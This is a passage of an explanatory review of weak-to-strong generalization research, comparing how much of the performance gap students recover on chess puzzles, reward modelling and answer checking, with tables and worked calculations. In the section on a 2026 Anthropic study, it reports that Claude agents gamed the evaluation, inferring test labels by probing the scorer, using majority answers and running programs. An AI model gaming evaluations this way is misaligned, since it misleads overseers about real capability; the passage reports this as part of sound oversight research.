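Whether students outperform their supervisor can also depend on the metric. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) trained only the final classification layer of each model, with GPT-2 as supervisor. Students beat the supervisor on all four datasets when measured by test loss, which accounts for how confident a wrong answer was. Accuracy held steady or rose on SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity (product reviews), but fell on BoolQ.

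*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used 28 smaller language models, one at a time, as supervisors to label data for the same student model, Qwen-7B. Within each dataset, the resulting students' error rates differed, and the differences closely tracked a measure of what the student's internal representations could capture but the supervisor's could not. Computing this measure required no correct labels. Ceiling accuracy could not have predicted the differences, because it depends on the student model and the dataset, which stayed the same.

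## Recovery on chess puzzles

On chess puzzles in 2023, PGR with a given weak supervisor fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Every student faced the same puzzles, and larger students solved more of them when trained on correct moves. So larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap even though the task was easier for them, as measured by ceiling accuracy.

### From a list of moves to the next move

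Lichess, a free chess website, makes its puzzles by going through hundreds of millions of games and re-analysing interesting positions with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Each puzzle has a position and the sequence of best moves that solves it. Burns and colleagues asked their models only for the first move.

The models saw only the moves so far, in standard notation, so they had to keep track of where every piece stood. The student and the supervisor each had a training set of 50,000 puzzles. All models were tested on the same 5,000 puzzles, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the puzzle's listed best move.

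The puzzles, unlike most of the language datasets, come with a measure of how hard each one is for people. Lichess treats every attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle that strong players fail to solve ends up with a high rating. Burns and colleagues printed two example puzzles, rated 695 and 2253. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 1500 should solve the first about 99% of the time and the second about 1% of the time.

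In the puzzle rated 695, the prompt lists 43 moves, counting each side's moves separately. The answer is Qxc1+: Black's queen takes a rook and gives check. White's bishop can take the queen, but this opens a line for Black's rook to give checkmate. In the puzzle rated 2253, the prompt lists 82 moves and the answer is Qf5, a queen move that neither captures nor gives check. A model that simply favours captures and checks might find the first answer, but not the second.

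These ratings are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. They reflect how well people solve the whole sequence, while the model has to find only the first move. Burns and colleagues also warned that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models.

### Larger students recovered a smaller share

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and students with vastly more pretraining compute were hardly more accurate than small ones. PGR was much higher with larger supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, though, PGR fell as the student grew.

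A student can improve and still have a lower PGR. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy *w* stays fixed while a larger model raises the student's accuracy from *s* to *s* + Δ*s* and the ceiling from *c* to *c* + Δ*c*. The new PGR is

$$\frac{(s-w)+\Delta s}{(c-w)+\Delta c},$$

which is a weighted average of the old PGR and Δ*s*/Δ*c*, the share of the extra ceiling that the student captured. PGR falls whenever this share is smaller than the old PGR. For example, with a supervisor at 30%, a student at 40% and a ceiling of 50%, PGR is 0.5. If a larger model has a ceiling of 70% but reaches only 44% on the weak labels, it has captured 4 of the 20 extra points, and PGR drops to 0.35.

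A higher ceiling therefore does not by itself improve recovery. The ImageNet experiment also suggested this, but it compared only two students, while the chess experiment covered many pairs of models. Neither experiment shows that a high ceiling causes low recovery, because the gap between student and supervisor also widens as the student grows, and that gap could be what lowers recovery. The language results also show that the trend can go the other way, although the chess experiment differed in using hard labels and more passes through the data.

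Better copying of supervisors is an unlikely cause, because larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, on chess as on the other tasks.

### Worse than no finetuning

The base models had some chess ability from pretraining, which included game records only from players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a good club player. Burns and colleagues wrote the puzzles in the same format, so a base model could attempt one by continuing the record. This zero-shot accuracy rose with model size. However, a base model tends to predict the move a good player would have made, which is often not the best move in a puzzle.

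Some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without finetuning. PGR does not include accuracy before finetuning, so it can be positive even when finetuning lowers accuracy. For example, if finetuning lowers a model's accuracy from 45% to 35%, with the supervisor at 20% and the ceiling at 70%, PGR is still 0.3.

This may explain the flat accuracy curves. Larger models start with more chess ability, so training on a poor player's moves can reduce their ability more. The weak labels may have lowered the large students' accuracy towards the supervisor's, while the accuracy they could have reached with correct labels kept rising with model size.

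### Open models in 2026

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports the same fall in PGR on chess, but it repeats findings and figures from the 2023 paper so closely that it should not count as a replication. Uzunoğlu and colleagues provided independent evidence in 2026, using two families of open models. The table shows their results for naive finetuning, with PGR calculated by the 2023 formula.

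| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 1B | 28.5% | 34.7% | 37.7% | 0.67 |
| OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 0.68 |
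| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 |

Without the same-size pairs, PGR does not fall steadily as students get larger in either family. In OLMo2, PGR fell by almost half between the 1B and 7B students, because the ceiling rose by 15.2 points and the student gained only 2.3. This resembles the 2023 results, but the 1B student is the same size as its supervisor. The gap between that supervisor and the ceiling model exists only because the supervisor trained on 10,000 puzzles and the ceiling model on 50,000. However, the range of sizes is far narrower than in 2023, so a slow decline could go unnoticed.

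On identical puzzles, the largest students in the two families had almost the same accuracy, but the OLMo2 student (38.3%) had a PGR of 0.38 and the other (38.1%) had a PGR of 0.95. The OLMo2 student had a more accurate supervisor and a higher ceiling, and each of these lowers PGR when the student's score stays the same. OLMo2's larger students had higher ceilings, and the family had lower recovery. The families also differ in pretraining, so the ceilings may not be the reason.

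A student reached 38.1% on the test puzzles by learning from a supervisor that got 6.9% right. Learning the form of an answer probably explains part of this gain, and may explain much of it, since even a bad move shows the student what a move looks like. Uzunoğlu and colleagues described each position by listing the pieces and their squares, and without finetuning the base models scored 0%, often because they did not write a valid move. Even with correct labels, the 1.7B student scored under 2% after 5,000 puzzles and nearly 19% after 10,000. The models used in 2023 already knew the format from pretraining, so they had less to gain in this way.

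Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish to check the supervisor's moves that their trust network had kept but the dataset marked as incorrect. Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move above the official answer. Replacing the kept moves with the official answers changed 4.73% of the labels and slightly lowered the accuracy of all four students they tested. Chess labels are therefore imperfect too, even though a very strong program produces them.

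A model can also outplay its teachers if their mistakes differ. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The paper proves that this can happen with low-temperature sampling, where the model mostly picks its most likely move. If players make different mistakes in similar positions, the good move can still be the most common one, so the model acts a little like a majority vote. This helps less with a single weak supervisor, which may make the same mistake whenever a certain kind of position comes up.

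### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Recovery on chess was good across small gaps and poor across large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with several small ones, a method they called bootstrapping. They put two intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the final student. The weak supervisor, the only model trained on correct moves, labelled 50,000 puzzles to train the first intermediate model, which was somewhat larger. That model labelled 50,000 new puzzles to train the second, still larger one, which labelled another 50,000 to train the final student.

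This raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Their accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas before it had levelled off as the distance from the first supervisor grew.

A made-up example shows why smaller steps can help. Suppose the first supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each step recovers half of the gap between the current supervisor and the next ceiling, the students reach 30%, 45% and 62.5%. The final student has then recovered 71% of the original gap between 20% and 80%. If a direct jump to the largest model recovers only 10% of that gap, the student reaches only 26%.

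In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues conjectured that this was because PGR did not fall with distance on those tasks, so there was less to gain from splitting up the jump. For language tasks, the arithmetic supports this conjecture. If each small step recovers 20% and the direct jump recovers 50%, the chain in the example ends at only 41%.

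The conjecture fits reward modelling less neatly. If every step recovers 10%, whatever its size, three steps recover about 19% of the original gap, while a direct jump recovers 10%. The chain should therefore still help, but on a gap of ten points the difference is less than one point, which a preliminary experiment could easily miss. The calculation also assumes that a model trained on weak labels is as good a supervisor as an equally accurate one trained on correct labels. It may be worse if it has picked up its own supervisor's systematic mistakes. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Burns and colleagues raised the related worry that repeated training on model outputs might lead to "model collapse", a progressive loss of quality.

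Later results on bootstrapping are mixed. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that adding one intermediate model improved generalization outside chess, with Mistral-7B as the final student. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the reverse with a different method, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the weaker model's assessment of them. All eight chains tested, each starting from a model with half a billion parameters, did worse than direct transfer. At 14 billion parameters, for example, the chain reached 76.8% and direct transfer 77.7%. Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

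On chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a chain of Qwen3 models with naive finetuning beat direct training by 3.1 points for the 4B student, 0.5 for the 8B and 1.0 for the 14B. As the 2023 conjecture would predict, the gain was largest for the 4B student, which had recovered the least under direct training. The two larger students were already close to their ceilings. When the trust network filtered the labels at each step, however, the 14B student at the end of the chain reached 48.2%, above both its ceiling of 39.9% and the 44.1% it reached with filtered labels straight from the smallest model. The quality of the training examples probably limited the naive chain.

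## Recovery on reward modelling and answer checking

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found the lowest recovery on reward modelling, although it is the closest of the three tasks to the technique's intended use, since developers train chat assistants to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The correct answer in reward modelling is whichever reply a human rater picked, and a different rater might have picked the other one, whereas the best move in a chess puzzle is the same for everyone. Answer checking, in which a model judges whether a maths solution or a program is correct, is a useful comparison because it also involves judging someone else's answer, but the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

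### From two scores to a probability

To turn a reward model's scores for replies A and B into a probability, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where *r* is the score of each reply and *σ* is the sigmoid. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of two points gives 88% and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a score has meaning only next to the scores of other replies. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the expected result. Because the model scores each reply separately, it can also grade a single new answer, which makes it convenient for reinforcement learning.

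Training on correct labels raises the score of the reply that the rater preferred relative to the other reply, while training on soft weak labels pulls the student's score difference towards the supervisor's. If the supervisor scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.0, the weak label is a 60% chance that A is better. A student that scores B two points above A is therefore trained towards scoring A 0.4 points above B.

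Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score, however small the lead. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* also compares this accuracy with how often a reward model picks the best of several answers. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a naively finetuned student ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly. Given four candidate answers, it picked the best one 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate of random choice.

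### The ChatGPT comparisons

Naive finetuning usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap on OpenAI's private ChatGPT training data. PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in pretraining compute. It stayed roughly level as student size increased, whereas it rose on language tasks and fell on chess.

Accuracies in the published graphs run from roughly 60% to 72%, so the gap between a supervisor and a student trained on correct labels is at most about 12 points. Recovering 10% of a 12-point gap would put the student about 1.2 points above its supervisor. On a test of 1,000 comparisons, that is about 12 more correct answers, whereas training on correct labels would add about 120.

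This result led Burns and colleagues to warn that reinforcement learning from human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. However, they did not train an assistant with any of these reward models. An assistant in training can find answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly, and accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't measure how often this would happen.

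### Training on the conversations without the ratings

Developers commonly start a reward model from a model already trained on examples of good answers. Burns and colleagues had started from base models, which lacked this training, and suspected that the task might not be salient enough to them. They therefore added a step called generative finetuning. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of each candidate reply in the ChatGPT conversations from the conversation before it.

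This step used every candidate reply, including those raters ranked worst, but left out the rankings. The student could learn what the conversations and replies looked like, but not directly which replies people preferred. Some information about preferences may still have leaked in, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies. Burns and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

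Generative finetuning improved the accuracy of both the students and the models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra step before calculating PGR. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

That increase could come from a general improvement in both strong models rather than from students getting better at avoiding their supervisors' mistakes. The weak supervisor did not get the extra finetuning step, so any such improvement counts as recovery. Suppose the supervisor scores 62%, the student 63% and the ceiling model 72%, for a PGR of 0.1. If generative finetuning adds two points to both strong models, the student is 3 points above the supervisor out of a gap of 12, and PGR rises to 0.25 even though the student is still nine points below its ceiling.

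Burns and colleagues also tried stopping each student's training when its accuracy on the correct test labels was highest. No real user could do this, since it requires the labels that are supposed to be unavailable. Early stopping alone typically added about five points of PGR, because students tended to overfit to the weak labels. Together with generative finetuning, it brought PGR to about 30% to 40%.

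Burns and colleagues called this competitive with the results on language tasks and chess. But the comparison favours reward modelling, because the language and chess results were obtained without the same help. On language tasks, using the correct labels instead of the weak ones to decide when to stop training added about ten points of PGR. The help narrowed the gap between the task families, but much of that gap would probably return if all of them received it.

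### Chat, maths and code in 2026

In Anthropic's 2026 study, Wen and colleagues compared chat preferences with answer checking. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student for all three tasks. Each task was a two-way choice, and the supervisor did better than chance on all of them. Each task had one test on data like the training data and another on different or harder data.

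| Task | Training data and matching test | Second test | PGR of the best AI-found method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 | 0.97 |
| Checking maths answers | DAPO-Math-17K problems | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.94 |
| Checking code | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems | 0.47 |

RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are public tests for reward models, AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and TACO is a collection of programming problems. Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so a model could not score well just by marking programs for hard problems as wrong.

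Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand. The first method trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on those the supervisor was confident about. The third drew out the student's own judgements without labels, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor choose better labels. A fifth baseline used a carefully written prompt and no training. Most of these methods had a PGR of around 0.2, and the best result on chat was 0.23.

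Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat task for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed methods, ran the training and shared their findings, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97. Each copy started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. In another run without assigned directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result.

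Several of the methods use the fact that swapping two replies should reverse the verdict. One, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the untrained student's internal representations that gives opposite answers when the replies are swapped. It gives more weight to weak labels that agree with those answers, trains the student, and then adjusts the student to be confident and consistent under swapping.

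A simpler method reached 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the weak labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then on all the weak labels at a lower learning rate. This method is similar to one of the baselines the researchers had tuned by hand but scored much higher, which shows that recovery can depend strongly on the details of training.

The chat scores are probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and used the scores to choose what to try next. They also found ways to cheat. They could work out the correct label of a test item by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the bias from picking the best of many attempts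 remained.

The maths and code results in the table are better evidence, because the agents had developed the method on chat alone. Wen and colleagues allowed retuning of its settings for the new tasks but no changes to the method itself. On code, its score of 0.47 was still about double that of the best human-tuned method.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was less successful. Anthropic's announcement says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' technical report identifies the method used as one that had reached 0.78 on chat. In this method, the untrained strong model compares each pair of replies several times, with different prompts and in both orders. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of pair, combines both models' judgements into new labels, and trains the student on them. The student's predictions then help improve the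 labels for another round.

On Anthropic's production data for chat helpfulness, the method improved accuracy by half a point, which was within noise. Wen and colleagues thought the gain was small because the base model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had only asked it to choose between A and B in a single word, and suspected that letting it reason first might work better.

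Wen and colleagues reported PGR but not the supervisor and ceiling accuracies behind it, so their results cannot show whether recovery on the three tasks varies with the ceilings. They do show that low recovery also occurs outside preference tasks. The best human-tuned method recovered about as much on chat as on code, even though code is judged by whether it works. With the best AI-found method, recovery was highest on chat and lowest on code, but the agents had developed the method on chat, and code had a second test with harder problems than those in the training set.

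### Public preference datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* gives the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies for six public datasets. The table lists the datasets in order of ceiling accuracy and shows the results for naive finetuning with Llama 3.2 1B as supervisor and Llama 3.1 8B as student, each tested on data like its training data.

| Dataset | Basis of the labels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
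|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | Human comparisons | 70.02% | 73.11% | 72.54% | 1.23 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Human comparisons | 69.47% | 72.60% | 72.64% | 0.99 |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings by GPT-4 | 74.94% | 76.68% | 77.31% | 0.73 |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded human preferences | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 0.32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which reply is safer | 85.92% | 90.83% | 89.28% | 1.46 |
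| RAIL | Responsible-AI criteria | 89.21% | 90.24% | 91.06% | 0.56 |

The two Anthropic datasets are parts of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons. On both, the student did about as well as the ceiling model or slightly better, while the 2023 students had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on ChatGPT data. Across the first four rows, PGR falls as the ceiling rises, whereas it would rise if harder tasks had lower recovery. PKU-SafeRLHF is an exception, with the second-highest ceiling and the highest PGR.

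These gaps are all small, however. The widest is 5.3 points, on HelpSteer3, whose test has only 915 pairs. The student's accuracy on that test has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.27 in PGR. For UltraFeedback, the standard error is about 0.43 in PGR. The three helpfulness datasets could therefore easily rank in a different order in a new test.

The difference from the 2023 results is also smaller in accuracy points than in PGR. The Llama students gained an average of 2.6 points over their supervisor, compared with roughly one point for a typical student on the ChatGPT data. Their developer had already trained the Llama models as chat assistants, which may have made people's preferences easier to elicit from them. The 2023 students were base models, and the largest had far more pretraining compute than their supervisors.

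With Qwen3 1.7B as supervisor and Qwen3 8B as student, the gaps between supervisor and ceiling were even narrower. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor averaged 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%, a difference of about one test pair in 1,222. The student reached 88.79%, for a PGR of about 10. On HelpSteer3, where the gap was 3.5 points, the student scored three points below its supervisor. Students also scored below their supervisors on UltraFeedback and RAIL.

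The confidence loss, which greatly raised recovery on language tasks in 2023, did better than naive finetuning in six of the twelve combinations of dataset and model family and worse in the other six. With the Llama models on HelpSteer3, it lowered the student's accuracy from 75.7% to 71.9%, below the supervisor's.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the preference data fixed and varied how much pretraining the student had. The students were 317 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-7B and 154 of Pythia-6.9B, and the supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The data came from HH-RLHF and CAI-Harmless. They trained only a final layer on top of each checkpoint.

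The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. Accuracy then improved with further pretraining, passed the supervisor's and levelled off. A large model is therefore not enough for positive recovery on preference data. Yao and colleagues used the same comparisons throughout, labelled by the same people or models, so the improvement came from what the student had learned beforehand.

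Weak preference labels can also be used to train the assistant directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Qwen2.5 0.5B labelled pairs of replies, and Qwen2.5 7B was trained on those labels with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more likely without a separate reward model. On harmlessness data from HH-RLHF, the win rate, or how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers, was 59.8% for the weak model, 61.5% for the strong model trained on the weak labels and 67.0% for the strong model trained on the original human preferences.

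That is a PGR of 0.23. It was 0.22 when the supervisor learned from helpfulness comparisons but labelled harmlessness ones. In a third experiment, the supervisor learned from comparisons of summaries and labelled replies according to how human they sounded. The win rate rose from 57.5% to 67.9%, with a ceiling of 83.0%, so PGR was 0.41. The higher recovery might come from the wider gap or the different data. Because win rate measures the quality of written answers as judged by another model, these values are not directly comparable with PGR for a reward model's accuracy.

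### When raters disagree

A reward model cannot agree with two people who prefer different replies, so how accurate it can be depends partly on how often raters agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT assistant, reports that the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

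The limit on a model's accuracy can be higher than 72.6%, because a model that predicts the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen rater more often than two randomly chosen raters match each other. If 80% of raters would prefer reply A, a model that picks A is right 80% of the time, but two raters agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

In general, let *d* be the margin between the two sides on a given pair of replies, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Two raters agree with probability (1 + *d*²)/2, while the best possible model matches a rater with probability (1 + *d*)/2. Averaged over all pairs, *d* is at least as large as the average of *d*² and no larger than its square root. If *a* is the average agreement between raters, then

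$$a \;\le\; \text{highest possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If raters agree 72.6% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair. The highest accuracies in the 2023 graphs, about 72%, are close to the lower limit. The ChatGPT comparisons were a different dataset, so this is only a rough guide, but disagreement between raters could plausibly explain a ceiling that low on its own.

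Accuracy on preference data can be low even without disagreement between people, though. The Llama ceiling was 77.3% on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers, compared with 79.3% on HelpSteer3, which collected preferences from several people. The experimenters had also removed pairs with tied scores, which should have excluded many of the close comparisons.

Disagreement among raters also explains the low ceiling in 2023 better than it explains the low recovery. If it acts like random label noise on the test, it lowers the ceiling but leaves PGR unchanged. It does make PGR less precise, but chance is unlikely to explain why the 2023 values were low for pairs of models of many different sizes. The low baselines on code checking in 2026 also suggest that something other than disagreement lowers recovery, because that task did not depend on raters' tastes.

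Disagreement that follows a pattern could lower recovery. People who label different datasets can have different instructions and habits. The preferred reply was the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, but in only 34% in RAIL. A Llama 8B model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels got 61.0% of the Anthropic Helpful comparisons right, against 72.6% for the same model trained on Anthropic's own labels. The conversations in the two datasets also differ, so labelling habits may explain only part of this gap.

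As with systematic label errors, the ceiling model can probably learn such habits more fully than the student. Some of the gap that the student fails to close may therefore reflect one group of raters' habits rather than better judgement about which answer is good. Experimenters could test this on the ChatGPT data by comparing recovery on pairs of replies where raters agreed with recovery on pairs where they disagreed, but they would need several raters' choices for each pair.

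## Whether ceiling accuracy predicts recovery across tasks

In the 2023 results, reward modelling had the lowest recovery and a low ceiling, while the language tasks had higher recovery and, on average, a higher ceiling. People often summarise this as weak supervision working on easy tasks and failing on hard ones. The table compares the three families and adds later results from open models. The 2025 and 2026 rows come from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, and from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. The sign ≈ marks rough values taken from graphs or remarks in the text.

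| Tasks | Supervisor accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Naive PGR | PGR as the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 2023 | ≈ 60–80% | ≈ 82%, averaged over some of the datasets | Over 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess, 2023 | Shown only as curves | Shown only as curves | ≈ 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more across small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling, 2023 | ≈ 60% and up | ≈ 72% at most | ≈ 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly level |
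| Language, 2025 (15 datasets) | 79.2% | 86.3% | 46%, with the confidence loss | Students of similar size |
| Chess, 2026 (OLMo2 7B and 13B) | 28.5% | 52.9–54.5% | 35–38% | No clear trend |
| Chess, 2026 (Qwen3 1.7B to 14B) | 6.9% | 23.0–39.9% | 68–95% | No clear trend |
| Preferences, 2026 (six datasets, Llama) | 69–89% | 73–91% | 32–146% | One student size |

### What three families can show

Three task families are too few to establish a trend. There are only six ways to rank them, so a ranking by ceiling accuracy that was unrelated to recovery would still match the recovery ranking one time in six. A correlation across three points would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 22 language datasets could have provided a much better test, because a study with that many points has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.57.

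It isn't clear which task family is hardest, because the order depends on whether ceiling accuracy is corrected for guessing. The OLMo2 13B model had a ceiling of 54.5% on chess, and the Llama model had one of 72.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. After the correction, the comparisons have the lower ceiling, about 45%.

A higher ceiling does not always mean higher recovery. Larger models generally had higher ceilings in all three task families, but PGR rose with student size only on language tasks.

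The tasks in the best-known chart from the 2023 study are also less comparable than they look, because Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 as the student for language and chess but a smaller model, at the level of GPT-3.5, for reward modelling. Using the smaller student probably had little effect on PGR, which hardly changed with student size on that task. But it may have lowered the ceiling and so made reward modelling look harder than it would have been for GPT-4.

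The size gap between supervisor and student also matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used preference signals from weaker models to align stronger ones, and found larger improvements when the two were close in size. A 7B student improved more with a 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one. The paper also concludes that stronger students gain more, because a 7B student with a 3B supervisor gained more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor. But the 7B student also had the stronger supervisor, which could explain the difference. Neither result is measured in PGR, but both are reasons to compare tasks only with the same pair of models.

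No published study seems to plot PGR against ceiling accuracy over many tasks with the same models and training. The six preference datasets from 2026 come closest. Across them, the rank correlation between ceiling accuracy and PGR is −0.31, which would mean slightly lower recovery on easier tasks. With six datasets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant, so this result is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction. Errors in measuring the ceilings also push the correlation downwards.

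### A 2024 paper that blames complexity

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama also report recovery for each family and offer a reason for the differences. They write that generalization is inconsistent across tasks, "with complex domains like reward modeling proving particularly challenging". However, they don't define or measure complexity, and they don't compare PGR with ceiling accuracy. Without a separate measure of complexity, the explanation is close to circular, since poor results are the main sign that a domain is complex.

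The paper's results would still be useful if they came from new experiments, but its figures for language tasks and reward modelling, like those for chess, seem to restate OpenAI's. Its median PGRs with and without the confidence loss match OpenAI's, as do its upper limit on reward modelling and its gain from generative finetuning. Only six of its 22 language datasets are among the 22 that OpenAI used, and two such different collections would be very unlikely to have the same medians.

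The description of the experiments has other problems. The methods section lists only language and chess tasks, but the results include ChatGPT reward modelling, for which OpenAI used private data. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama say they reached the GPT-4 models through OpenAI's public interface and replaced each model's final layer, although that interface gives customers no access to a model's layers. They also say they converted every language task to a two-way choice, but their list labels several as multi-class and one as regression.

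The paper reports some numbers that OpenAI's paper does not, such as a PGR of 0.55 without bootstrapping. It does not break these numbers down by family, so they don't explain why recovery differs between families.

### Differences in training

The pattern could also come from the experiments rather than from the tasks. Burns and colleagues trained the three families in different ways:

| Setting | Language | Chess | Reward modelling |
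|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Answer | One of two options | A written move | The better of two replies |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Items per training step | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None | None |

They reported no experiment that trained one family with another's settings, so the effect of each difference is partly a matter of reasoning.

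**Early stopping** should raise PGR, and it is the only difference whose effect was measured directly. On language tasks, ideal stopping, which uses the correct labels to choose the best moment, gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end and about 10 points higher than stopping on the weak labels. The students actually stopped on the weak labels, which therefore raised their PGR by about 5 points. On reward modelling, ideal stopping added about 5 points.

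The gap between the two families would therefore shrink by about 5 points if neither used early stopping, and grow by about 5 if both used ideal stopping. For the largest students, the gap was often 40 points or more, so early stopping explains little of it. There is no measurement of early stopping's effect for chess.

More passes through the data should lower PGR, since longer training brings the student closer to a copy of its supervisor. The chess students made five passes through 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32, or about 7,800 training steps. In one of the 2023 side experiments, SciQ yielded about 23,000 items, and two passes through half of those take only about 700 steps, possibly fewer with early stopping. The chess students therefore had far more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes.

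On reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often began to fall well before the end of a single pass. If this also happened on chess, training for five passes could greatly reduce accuracy, especially for the largest students. That might help to explain why PGR fell as chess students grew, but not fully, because larger chess students agreed with their supervisors less often. The number of passes cannot explain the result on reward modelling, which had the fewest passes and the lowest recovery.

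**Hard labels** should probably lower PGR too. For a two-way question, let *z* be the log-odds of the student's probability *p*, and *y* the label. The cross-entropy loss *L* then changes with *z* at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p-y,$$

so the size of *p* − *y* is the strength of the push on the student. Take a student that is undecided, at 50%. If the supervisor is 60% sure of "yes", a soft label pushes with a strength of 0.1 and a hard label with 0.5. If the supervisor is 95% sure, the strengths are 0.45 and 0.5. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, which means that labels with 60% confidence were wrong about 40% of the time. Hard labels give these doubtful labels as much weight as the reliable ones.

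However, soft labels could make the supervisor easier to copy, because they contain more detail about it. Burns and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of label on the same task. But recovery in reward modelling was still poor with soft labels, and in 2026 the larger Qwen3 students recovered 68% to 95% of the gap on chess from a supervisor's written moves.

**Having to write a move** makes it harder to profit from disagreeing with the supervisor. On a two-way question, a student that rejects a wrong answer is automatically right. On a chess puzzle, it can reject a bad move and choose another bad one. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is *w*, and the student repeats a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. When the student rejects a wrong answer, let *q* be the chance that its own answer is right. Then

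$$\text{student accuracy} = wa + (1-w)(1-b)\,q.$$

On a two-way question, *q* is 1. With *w* = 60%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 60%, the student reaches 70%. If *q* is 0.5 instead, it reaches 62%. With a ceiling of 90%, PGR is 0.33 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, although the student copies the supervisor equally often in both. The effect could be smaller in practice, because a supervisor's wrong chess moves may be more varied, and so harder to copy, than its wrong answers to two-way questions.

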